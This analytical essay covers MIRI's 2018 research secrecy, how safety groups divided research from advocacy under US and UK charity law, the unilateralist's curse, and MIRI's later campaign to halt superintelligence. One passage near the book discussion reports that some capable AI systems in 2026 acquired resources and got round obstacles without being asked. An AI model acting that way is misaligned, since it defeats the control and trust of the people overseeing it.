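MIRI became more cautious in 2018, when it made its research "nondisclosed by default". Its researchers would keep most new results inside the organisation unless MIRI decided there was a good reason to release them. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the policy was meant to prevent misuse and other risks that could come from spreading sensitive safety research.

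Nate Soares, who announced the policy, worried that trying to understand intelligence more clearly could unexpectedly reveal ways to make AI more capable. He also thought secrecy would help researchers think. Some had been avoiding new ideas until they had worked out whether the ideas might be dangerous. They would not need to do this if nobody expected them to publish.

The policy could delay dangerous AI only if MIRI discovered something that the companies would not soon find for themselves. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that its main new research had largely failed, so it may have had little to hide. That does not make the policy unreasonable, since nobody could have known this in 2018, and MIRI could not take back a dangerous result after publishing it. MIRI also still published some research. In 2018 it released *Embedded Agency*, a series on how to reason about agents that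 are part of the world, and in 2021 Scott Garrabrant presented a new approach to causal inference.

Recruitment became harder, partly because applicants could not read most of the new work before deciding whether to join. Young researchers also had to consider what work they could show another employer after several years at MIRI. Established people could take that risk more easily. Edward Kmett, a prolific developer in the programming language Haskell, joined the year the policy began.

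The loss of outside checking mattered more for research with so few precedents. Only colleagues could find the mistakes in MIRI's unpublished work, and they were likely to share its assumptions. Dai had made a similar complaint about strategy in 2013. Much of what Yudkowsky and his colleague Carl Shulman thought about AI had never been written down, and Dai argued that it was not a good guide even for MIRI, because outsiders could not examine it. Muehlhauser agreed that the situation was bad and said he had tried many ways to get the ideas written down.

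Dai therefore wanted MIRI to discuss strategy more openly and to be more careful about sharing its mathematics. That makes sense if strategic arguments are harder to turn into working AI than technical results are. But strategic arguments, above all those in *Superintelligence*, had impressed Musk and Altman, who did not need technical results to start a company. Open debate about strategy would therefore have carried its own information hazard.

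MIRI kept its credibility with its largest institutional funder under the policy. In 2020, despite earlier reservations, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $7.7 million over two years, MIRI's largest grant up to then. AI developers had less reason to trust MIRI without seeing its work. MIRI could not use its researchers' recent attempts to make AI safe to persuade developers who doubted that the problem was as difficult as it claimed, because those developers could not examine them.

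## Dividing the work among organisations: skills, law and shared reputation

MIRI's secrecy may have suited its research, but it left MIRI with less to show the AI developers it hoped to influence. One way to avoid such conflicts is to leave research to some organisations and advocacy to others. The arguments for separating them are that they require different skills, that the law limits lobbying by charities, and that a campaign could damage the researchers' reputation.

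### Different skills

A mathematician may need months of uninterrupted work on one problem, while a campaigner has to answer a journalist the same afternoon or reach a committee before it votes. Few people do both well, and someone good at choosing mathematicians may be a poor judge of campaigners. FHI had excellent researchers but neglected politics even inside Oxford, where its survival was at stake.

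FHI's staff did plan a division of labour over time. According to Sandberg, they looked for neglected topics, showed that progress was possible, and handed each topic to others as it matured. AI governance roughly followed this pattern, although Oxford's restrictions determined when the team left.

But the difference in skills only shows that research and advocacy need different people, who could still work for the same organisation, as physicists and press officers do at universities. An organisation's size matters more. When MIRI argued from comparative advantage in 2013, it had five full-time employees, so one campaigner would have been a fifth of the staff. FHI had about 40 at its peak and could have supported a separate team.

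### How much a US charity may lobby

MIRI and FLI are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. The IRS says such a charity may do some lobbying, but risks its tax exemption if attempts to influence legislation become a "substantial part" of its activities. A cautious director would find it hard to tell from that phrase how much lobbying is allowed.

A charity can get a definite limit on its lobbying by filing a short form, the 501(h) election. Only the money it spends on lobbying then counts towards that limit. Under the sliding scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the charity may spend 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending on lobbying, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of anything above $1.5 million, up to a total of $1 million.

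Under the Internal Revenue Code, a charity that spends $6.5 million a year on its charitable purposes, close to what MIRI expected to spend in 2020, may spend up to $475,000 on lobbying. This limit is $225,000 for the first $1.5 million plus 5 per cent of the remaining $5 million, or $250,000. Only a quarter of the limit, $118,750, may go on "grass roots" lobbying, which means appeals to the public to support or oppose legislation.

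If the charity spent $600,000 on lobbying in one year, it would owe a 25 per cent tax on the $125,000 above its limit, or $31,250. It would lose its exemption only if its average spending over four years exceeded 150 per cent of either limit, according to the IRS's draft *2008 Schedule C (Form 990 or 990-EZ) Instructions* (2008). For this charity, that means an average of more than $712,500 a year on all lobbying or $178,125 on appeals to the public.

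The limit is proportionally tightest for the largest charities. It stops rising once a charity's spending reaches $17 million, so a charity that spends $50 million a year can use only 2 per cent of that for lobbying, compared with about 7 per cent in the example.

### Why most publicity is not lobbying

These sums look small for an organisation that wants to change the law, but they cover only a narrow part of advocacy. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define lobbying in *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*. A message to a legislator counts as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and takes a view on it. A message to the public normally counts as grass roots lobbying only if it does both and also encourages people to act, for example by asking them to write to their senators.

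A book, film or open letter warning that AI could cause extinction therefore falls outside the definition unless it also backs a particular measure and urges people to act on it. Even a newsletter article that recommends passing a pending bill does not count without a call to action.

In one example in the regulations, an organisation opposes a bill to make gun ownership illegal by running three weeks of advertisements with pictures of a family being robbed at gunpoint. A committee is due to vote five days after the last advertisement, but public pressure forces the bill's withdrawal before then. None of the advertisements counts as grass roots lobbying, because none asked anyone to do anything. If the vote had gone ahead, they could have fallen under a special rule for paid advertisements shortly before votes on highly publicised bills.

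A charity may publish a study that takes sides on a bill without using its lobbying allowance, provided that the study presents the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions and does not directly urge them to act. Decisions by government agencies do not count as legislation, so a charity can also propose detailed rules for AI companies to an agency without using the allowance.

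The law gives researchers one good reason to keep a campaign in a separate organisation. Suppose a charity gives a one-sided report on a bill to 50 people, and two months later posts it to 10,000 others with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The costs of preparing the report and the letter can then both count as grass roots lobbying. If an unrelated organisation had sent out the report, the tax authority would need clear and convincing evidence that the two had cooperated before it could count the charity's research costs as lobbying.

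### Campaign bodies and British charities

An organisation that wants to lobby without these limits can register under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" organisations. According to the IRS, lobbying can be its only activity if the laws it seeks are relevant to its purposes. It may also take some part in election campaigns, as long as this is not its primary activity. But donors generally cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income, as they can with gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity.

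A charity that loses its status through excessive lobbying cannot become a 501(c)(4) organisation afterwards. A charity's founders therefore do better to create a separate organisation for lobbying while the charity is still in good standing. For example, the Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, created the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbied Congress in 2025.

Britain has no percentage limit on charities' political activity. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, which applies in England and Wales, a charity cannot exist in order to change the law, but it can seek such a change to further a charitable purpose. It may put all its resources into political activity for a time, as long as this does not become its continuing and sole activity.

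In the Commission's example, a group founded to oppose an airport runway could not register as a charity, but a group founded to protect the environment could register and then campaign against the same runway. By the same reasoning, a body whose only aim was a legal ban on superintelligence probably could not register, while a centre for studying catastrophic risks could support a ban as part of its wider work. Oxford and Cambridge are charities, so these principles applied to FHI and still apply to CSER.

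British rules are stricter than American ones in that they count attempts to change government policy or the decisions of public bodies, including the United Nations, as political activity. Pressure on a private company does not count, so a British charity could ask an AI company to stop training a model, but asking a ministry to make the company stop would be political.

The Charity Commission has found some charities too cautious about campaigning, and it allows a charity to work alongside a linked campaign body that is not a charity. Some campaigners have set up independent organisations. ControlAI, which leaves technical research to others, campaigned in Britain for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and had the support of more than 100 parliamentarians by December 2025.

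The legal argument for separation is therefore strongest for an organisation that wants to spend heavily on lobbying over particular bills. Before 2015, the four groups were seeking attention and research money much more than new laws, so they had little legal reason to avoid publicity.

### One circle of people

A separate campaign body protects researchers' reputations only if outsiders see it as separate from them. The four organisations had different names and were legally separate, but several people had ties to more than one.

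| | MIRI | FHI | CSER | FLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Praised its Summit to GiveWell | Paid for some of its administrator's time, for work on CSER | Co-founder and early donor | Co-founder; paid for the Puerto Rico conference |
| Elon Musk | – | Donor | Adviser | Gave $10 million for research grants |
| Nick Bostrom | Its staff spent over 100 hours commenting on his book | Founder and director | Adviser; joint grant applicant | Conference speaker; grant recipient |
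| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | – | Administrator | Acting manager, then founding executive director | – |

Funding also connected the organisations, since Musk's gift to FLI paid for grants to FHI's researchers. Ó hÉigeartaigh travelled by bus between Oxford and Cambridge, and Sandberg jokes that he was the only person known to be able to work on the journey.

The groups advertised these ties. When Musk made his gift to FLI in January 2015, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk introduced him as its adviser and called FLI's staff "our colleagues". This made sense for a new centre, which gained standing from a famous donor, but publicising the connection also made it harder for either group to disown the other later.

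Critics rarely distinguished between the organisations. Andrew Ng dismissed fears of evil machines regardless of which group had expressed them, and in 2023 *Nature* complained about stories of existential risk in general. If a campaign had made the whole subject look foolish, a research centre would have suffered even with a separate name and bank account.

Dividing the work among organisations protected it better against trouble inside any one of them. CSER survived FHI's closure despite their close ties. If a single institute had held all the staff and money, a dispute like FHI's with one university faculty could have ended all the work.

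The overlap should also affect how outsiders count endorsements. Tallinn had co-founded CSER and FLI, and Bostrom had advised or worked with both of them and FHI, so agreement among the three groups was weaker evidence than it appeared. A journalist who heard the same warning from all three might have mistaken it for three independent judgements.

### The unilateralist's curse

Separate organisations can also each make their own mistakes. FHI's researchers studied this problem in general terms in a 2013 working paper and then in a journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). They consider people who all want to serve the common good and can each take some action alone. If everyone relies on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for the whole group, so the group will act too often.

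The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner tends to pay too much because the highest bid usually comes from someone who has overestimated the value. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, to do it. He imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

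In the mathematical model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each group's estimate is V plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose five groups are considering an alarming advertising campaign about AI that would do harm, with V = −1. Their errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

A group will run the campaign only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16 per cent, so each group has an 84 per cent chance of correctly holding back. The chance that all five hold back is 0.84⁵, or about 42 per cent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 per cent. With ten groups it would be 82 per cent. No group is reckless or biased in this example, since each is as likely to underestimate the campaign's value as to overestimate it.

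The reverse problem arises when any one group can block a plan. Suppose the five groups are considering a beneficial joint statement, with a true value of +1, and all of them must sign. Each has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, so the statement fails 58 per cent of the time.

This affects how organisations should divide their work. If five groups each keep a press office and act independently, any of them can make the mistake. If four leave publicity to the fifth, only that one can, and the chance of the harmful campaign falls to 16 per cent. MIRI's 2014 plan to leave most outreach to others was a step in this direction, although it still left three organisations and Stuart Russell to do it.

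### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", by which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways to follow it.

The first is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This may be enough if they disagree only because some of them lack information. But discussion takes time and may not settle the disagreement, and sharing the information may itself be the dangerous act.

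The second is for each group to correct its own estimate. A group should ask how good the campaign would look if no other group were in favour, since its decision matters only in that case. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a group should be when the values of possible actions also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With four groups, each should act only if its estimate is above 1. For the harmful campaign, this reduces the chance that any of the four goes ahead from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. The extra caution would rarely stop a campaign with a value of +1, which would still go ahead 94 per cent of the time.

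The third is for groups to keep their own opinions but let someone else decide, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They could follow existing laws and customs or take a majority vote. In the example with five groups, the chance that at least three favour the harmful campaign is only 3 per cent. If a vote is impossible, each group can try to imagine how it would go.

Deciding who should vote is hard. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people lack the means to act because they already decided that acting would be a mistake. If only groups with press offices could vote on publicity, the vote would exclude any group that never opened one because it thought publicity harmful.

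### When the groups share sources and friends

The 58 per cent figure applies if the groups' errors are independent. But the groups read the same books, took money from some of the same donors and met at the same conferences, so an error in one group's thinking was likely to appear in the others'. The next table shows the results for the five groups and the harmful campaign when some or all of the error is shared.

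| Errors | At least one group favours the campaign | A majority favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 58% | 3% |
| Half of the variance shared | 41% | 11% |
| Entirely shared | 16% | 16% |

Shared opinions make it less likely that one group will act against the others, but they also make a vote less useful. If the groups share all their errors, five votes contain no more information than one. Bostrom and colleagues make the related point that voting reduces systematic bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent.

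MIRI and FHI disagreed about how much effort to put into mathematics, but Bostrom's arguments influenced all four organisations. A vote among them on whether to publicise the risk of extinction would have been a poor substitute for asking outsiders, such as AI researchers who doubted the argument.

### How far the curse applies

The main objection is that dissidents and inventors have often done good by acting against the wishes of almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether their principle would have improved history as a whole. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission to argue against them.

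They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that people in the past were often too obedient, in which case a tendency to act alone would have partly corrected for this. Modern scientists win prizes for originality, so they may need less encouragement to act alone.

Stuart Armstrong of FHI accepted the theory of the unilateralist's curse but thought society already deals with many such cases. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a scientist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. The scientist should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such dangers. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for small chances of extreme harm, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three groups.

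Armstrong's test separates the kinds of advocacy better than the general theory does. A campaigner who proposes a bad law still has to persuade a legislature, where opponents can speak and vote against it. Publicity has weaker checks, because other experts can answer a misleading article, but they can't undo it once an ambitious investor has learned that advanced AI might be powerful. OpenAI's founding fits the pattern even better, since a few people went ahead with something that Yudkowsky and Hassabis both thought harmful, although rivalry with Google was a motive as well as the common good.

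The model also cannot show whether the groups should have spoken publicly, because it assumes that the campaign's true value is negative. If public warnings were valuable, caution by every group could have delayed them.

### The case for keeping them together

The best argument for combining advocacy and research in one organisation is that researchers make better witnesses. A legislator may ask how an AI company would detect a dangerous ability, or what would change the witness's mind, and someone who has worked on the question can answer without relying on a prepared statement. FHI's researchers were in demand for this reason. Allan Dafoe spoke to the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and several junior researchers took temporary government posts to advise on technology, according to Sandberg.

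US law also favours technical work. If a charity sends a congressional committee written testimony against a bill, the cost counts as lobbying. The Code of Federal Regulations exempts technical advice that a committee has requested in writing, and committees are more likely to request it from people with recognised expertise.

Advocates who lose touch with research can also keep repeating claims after the evidence has changed. A campaigner still quoting the 2022 AI Impacts survey a year later on when machines might outperform people would have been badly out of date. Someone whose picture of dangerous AI came from MIRI's early papers might still describe a machine that reasons by formal proof, and an official who had used a chatbot would wonder how that related to current systems.

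Contact with officials also helps researchers, because officials ask questions that specialists may not have considered. But a research group that campaigns for a law has a reason to play down results that weaken its case, and readers who know about the campaign may distrust even its honest work. FHI published Eric Drexler's challenge to Bostrom's picture of AI. An organisation campaigning on the basis of that picture would have found this harder.

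A research charity with a separate campaign body gets some of the benefits of both combining and separating the work if the two stay in regular contact. Researchers can correct the campaigners' claims and testify to committees when asked, while the campaign body pays for the lobbying. This does less to protect the researchers' reputation, because the contact that keeps the campaign accurate also shows outsiders how close the two organisations are.

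MIRI kept research and advocacy in one organisation. In late 2024, a member of its communications team told Roko, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, that MIRI had a new technical governance team, a communications team and some remaining alignment research. It also did some work in Washington, though its status as a 501(c)(3) charity limited this.

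## The case for advocacy first: MIRI and FLI since 2023

In 2023 MIRI put advocacy ahead of research. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, announced the new strategy in early 2024. MIRI would pursue policy, communications and research, with research probably the lowest priority. It wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until humanity understood such systems far better. Its communications work was mainly meant to help secure that agreement.

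### Research would come too late

MIRI based its case for advocacy on a pessimistic forecast about technical research. Its own main research programme had largely failed by 2020, and its leaders thought most researchers elsewhere were avoiding the hardest part of the problem. In a written statement to the US Senate, Bourgon said that after more than a decade of research humanity was "nowhere near" solving alignment, and that a solution might take several generations.

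MIRI doubted that so much time remained. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AI would match human abilities in all areas. The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6, partly because one person answered 52.

Research alone will fail if the work needs generations and only a decade is left, but both estimates came from MIRI, whose staff presumably joined because they already thought the problem was hard and urgent. The failed programme is good evidence that MIRI's approaches did not work, but weaker evidence about approaches nobody there had tried. A reader commenting on MIRI's announcement similarly argued that the few people who had tried to solve alignment shared many of the same basic concepts, so philosophical work by people who thought differently might still produce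 fast progress.

### A better reception than expected

MIRI had also become more hopeful about persuading people. In March 2023 FLI published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. He wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. According to Stewart, who edits MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

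In May the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In December Chuck Schumer, who then led the Senate, and three other senators invited Bourgon and 15 others to a forum on AI. Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI would lead to a doomsday scenario. Bourgon wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

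Page views measure curiosity, and some readers may have thought the article absurd. The question at the forum is less surprising because the forum's official subject included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The one-sentence statement is the best evidence of the three, because the signatories included the people building the technology. But they did not endorse any particular measure, so they could sign and continue their work, as AI researchers had done with FLI's letter in 2015. MIRI had good grounds for saying that people would listen, but much less evidence that they would accept a halt.

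### Comparing two unlikely outcomes

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

What MIRI should do depends on how much difference its work can make, so this comparison is not enough to decide the question. Suppose that governments have a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to a halt in time, and that researchers have a 1 per cent chance of solving alignment in time. If a year of MIRI's work would add 0.01 percentage points to the first chance and 0.1 points to the second, MIRI should do research, even though the halt is five times as likely.

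MIRI also had some evidence that a month of a MIRI writer's time was more valuable than a month of a MIRI researcher's, though it did not put the argument this way. Years of well-funded research had produced little that its leaders still had hope in, while one magazine article had come up in the White House press room.

Even while calling for a halt, MIRI wanted humanity to build superintelligence one day, and said it would be a tragedy if that never happened. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. Others at MIRI varied in how hopeful they were about this plan. The case for advocacy first is therefore about when to do the technical work, since someone must do it eventually.

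MIRI had a smaller request in case governments would not agree to halt AI development. It asked them to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, monitoring and technical controls they would need if they later decided to halt it. An official could support this without believing that a halt was necessary yet.

### Candour or moderation

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, save up MIRI's credibility and stay within the Overton window, the range of views people can voice in public without seeming extreme. She replied, "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it."

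Duleba argued that plenty of organisations already took the moderate approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something weaker in public. She thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them. Her main reason was that MIRI wanted a very drastic measure, and she did not believe legislators would adopt it unless they understood that they and their children might die. She accepted that some people might stop inviting MIRI to meetings.

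Her first reason is about filling a gap, so it supports having one blunt organisation among many cautious ones, but not making them all blunt. The last reason depends on MIRI's belief that the usual bargaining would turn any law into an ineffective compromise. If that is right, MIRI has little to lose by offending moderates. But if a weak law would reduce the danger slightly, or give officials something to strengthen later, the moderates' work is useful and an uncompromising ally could lose them votes.

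Candour also makes disagreement clear. One critic of the strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20 per cent, and thought several people at MIRI put it above 80 per cent unless there was a global pause. He expected AI to be very good for people now alive, so he thought MIRI was likely to do harm. A vaguer message might have kept his sympathy, but he still would not have supported a halt.

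### Objections to the change

MIRI printed a dissent by one of its staff in the announcement. The dissenter accepted a short-term push for regulation but thought research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium and long term. MIRI could supply technical work that regulators needed, such as safety standards and ways to measure whether a system met them. The dissenter wanted stronger research arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision-makers in AI laboratories, and expected more from influencing the laboratories than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

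That forecast has held up fairly well. Three years after the change of strategy, people inside the companies had moved further towards MIRI's position than the US Congress had.

Another reader of the announcement thought that MIRI would probably fail at politics and succeed only in putting people off technical research. There is no good evidence that this happened, though it would be hard to detect. A young mathematician who believes MIRI's claim that alignment will come too late has an obvious reason to choose another career. MIRI's shift away from technical research probably mattered less than that message, since MIRI continued some alignment research and AI companies were hiring their own safety researchers.

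### The new teams and their research

MIRI had to hire people for work its mathematicians and programmers were not trained to do. By the end of 2025 its communications team had about seven full-time members, counting Yudkowsky and Soares, more than MIRI's entire staff in 2013. The team concentrated first on what it called "rock" content, such as a book and a website that would stay useful for years. It treated social media and news interviews as "wave" content that might lead people to the rock content. It decided not to organise protests or build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, because others were better at both.

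The Technical Governance Team started in 2024 with two researchers and a plan to grow to between five and eight. It studies how governments could restrict AI, comments on proposed rules and briefs officials. Its 2025 research agenda, by Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists about 400 questions and sorts most of them under four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. They rated the dangers of each:

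| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries build an off switch, then halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| The US government races to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. They favour the first scenario, but concede that it would be difficult to carry out, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. Some of the agenda's questions, such as how to measure an American lead, would help someone pursuing a different scenario. But Barnett and Scher say openly that they want the research to make a halt possible, so the agenda is mostly policy advocacy, though it includes serious strategy research.

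The team later drafted a treaty to stop dangerous advances while letting people keep using today's safe applications (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Soares described how such a deal could work in an interview with the Brazilian magazine Exame, *Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes* (2026). Training the most advanced models takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so the United States and China could treat the chips like nuclear material, record where they are and let international inspectors monitor them. He thought an agreement between those two countries alone would be enough to stop anyone else from reaching superintelligence.

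The plan depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge numbers of chips for training. Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing power each time it runs, which a limit on training might not cover. In August 2026 MIRI published a study of how growing use of this method could affect such limits.

### The book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone on Earth. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* non-fiction list, and interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. Its endorsers included Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called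 the book essential, while others dismissed it.

MIRI also wrote that several members of Congress had told it the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It did not name them or any vote they had changed, and their praise may have been politeness. MIRI said it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote one of the longest replies, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Matthew Barnett, not MIRI's Peter Barnett). They work at Mechanize, which critics accuse of helping to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the dispute. They complained that the book relied on stories and analogies and offered almost no empirical evidence, which left them nothing definite to test.

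A critic had made a similar complaint about MIRI's arguments in the comments on its 2024 communications strategy. Another reader answered that people can know where something will end without knowing the route. Scientists can estimate the climate in 2100, for example, but cannot forecast the weather two months ahead. That is true, but a climate model that covers 2100 also produces estimates for 2040, and an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can usually say where telescopes will see it next month. A theory of how AI will kill everyone should likewise imply something about AI before then.

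MIRI's theory does have such implications, though they are loose. If almost any goal gives an AI system reason to acquire resources and get round obstacles, fairly capable systems should sometimes do so without anyone asking them to, and some did in 2026. A critic can fairly reply that MIRI's early writers imagined a small team programming a self-improving AI and did not foresee that companies would train huge neural networks that understand ordinary requests and mostly carry them out.

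### MIRI's money and plans

In late 2024 MIRI did not know whether the donors who had funded its mathematical research would also fund advocacy. It had about $16 million in reserves and was spending $5 million to $6 million a year. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, more than half of them for the first time, and that a fund matched $1.6 million of it. The total of $3.4 million was a record for a MIRI fundraiser but little more than half of the target.

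Two large gifts then made the shortfall unimportant. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune had paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. Together with the fundraiser, the gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves.

MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025. Its central estimate for 2026 was about $8 million, made up of $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and $2.6 million for running the organisation. Most of the research was on governance, so technical alignment research had become a small part of the budget.

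MIRI's plans for 2026 included making less new material and helping other people warn their own audiences. It also wanted to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments worked. MIRI had lacked a good measure of its outreach in 2013, and it still needed someone to develop one more than two years after putting communications first.

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes the organisation's work in the first half of the year. MIRI launched AI StopWatch, a daily service of news and commentary. It also covers jobs, privacy and robots, and MIRI hopes that readers drawn by those subjects will go on to read about extinction. The governance team had six papers at a machine-learning conference workshop. In *The Hill*, a newspaper read in Congress, MIRI called for the US government to lead a worldwide halt.

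### FLI's pause letter and its later statement

FLI asked researchers for very little in its 2015 letter, and nearly all of those at its conference signed. In its 2023 letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, FLI instead called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter describes an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators cannot understand or reliably control. More than 30,000 people signed, among them Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

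No laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. Musk started his own AI company that year. The letter failed to bring about the pause it called for, and this was clear within six months because FLI had set a clear threshold and a period. But it started a debate about extinction in newspapers and parliaments. The one-sentence statement followed two months later, signed by people including company heads who had not agreed to pause.

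In October 2025 FLI made a different request. Its statement on superintelligence called for a ban on development until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It set no date or technical threshold. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement had 32,214 signatures when a supporter wrote *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*.

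The supporter argued that the statement did not need to specify a policy, because its purpose was to make it widely known that people objected to building superintelligence under present conditions. He also pointed out that the loudest opponents did not expect superintelligence within the next few years, so by their own forecast a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development in that time.

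This is a clever reply to people who call the ban drastic, but it also shows that FLI gave up a clear test of compliance. A company could break the 2023 request by starting a training run, but nobody could say exactly what would break the 2025 one. The broader aim attracted people from the political right and left who might never have agreed on a limit for training. Neither campaign has produced the restriction it called for, although a year is a short time to judge the second, which sought a lasting restriction.

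### Public opinion

The public was already worried in 2023. In a poll that September by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 63 per cent of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. In 2026, according to Kiến Thức's *Cựu kỹ sư Google cảnh báo AI có thể diệt vong*, 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was advancing too fast, and about 52 per cent of people in a global survey by Stanford University said AI made them nervous. The article is a second-hand source and does not name the American pollster.

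The similarity between 63 and 64 per cent means little, because the questions were different. Someone can think AI is moving too fast because they are worried about their job or their electricity bill. The 2023 figure suggests that advocates had less persuading to do than they had feared, since most people leaned towards their view after only a few months of public argument. The public mostly lacked urgency, and a voter may tell a pollster that superintelligence should be illegal but never mention it to a candidate.

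Experiments give better evidence that warnings change minds, at least briefly. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, headlines about extinction made people rate the danger slightly higher. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, tested Yudkowsky's *TIME* article on readers, and one of its members told MIRI that the results were good, though he thought the article's tone was unprofessional. MIRI reported that views also changed in a survey taken before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. However, people who choose to attend such a talk are unusually interested, and none of these results shows how long the effect lasts.

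### What governments did

Legislators have moved more slowly than the public. In April 2026, more than two years after the forum that had encouraged MIRI, Senator Bernie Sanders held a forum on the existential threat of AI. He called for international cooperation and said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate.

The more realistic bills call for companies to provide information and accept outside checks. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal proposal that would require leading developers to hire licensed auditors to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The draft did not force companies to follow the auditors' advice. Internationally, Clark (2026) noted in *Import AI 471* that ministers from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States had included three paragraphs on AI in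 a joint security statement in August.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed what the White House called an accord on superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies would police themselves. They agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

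These results are poor by the standard MIRI set in 2024, when it said that compromises would not save anyone. A moderate campaigner could count them as progress, because auditors may find problems that companies would have hidden, and officials who have supervised an audit will be better prepared to supervise a halt. MIRI's own request for an off switch relies on that kind of gradual preparation, which is slightly at odds with its contempt for compromise.

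### The companies' own staff ask for brakes

MIRI reported that in June 2026 Anthropic came out in favour of giving the world a way to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI down if that ever became necessary. *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (MLex, 2026) quotes the statement, which refers to "technical and governance tools" and an international effort.

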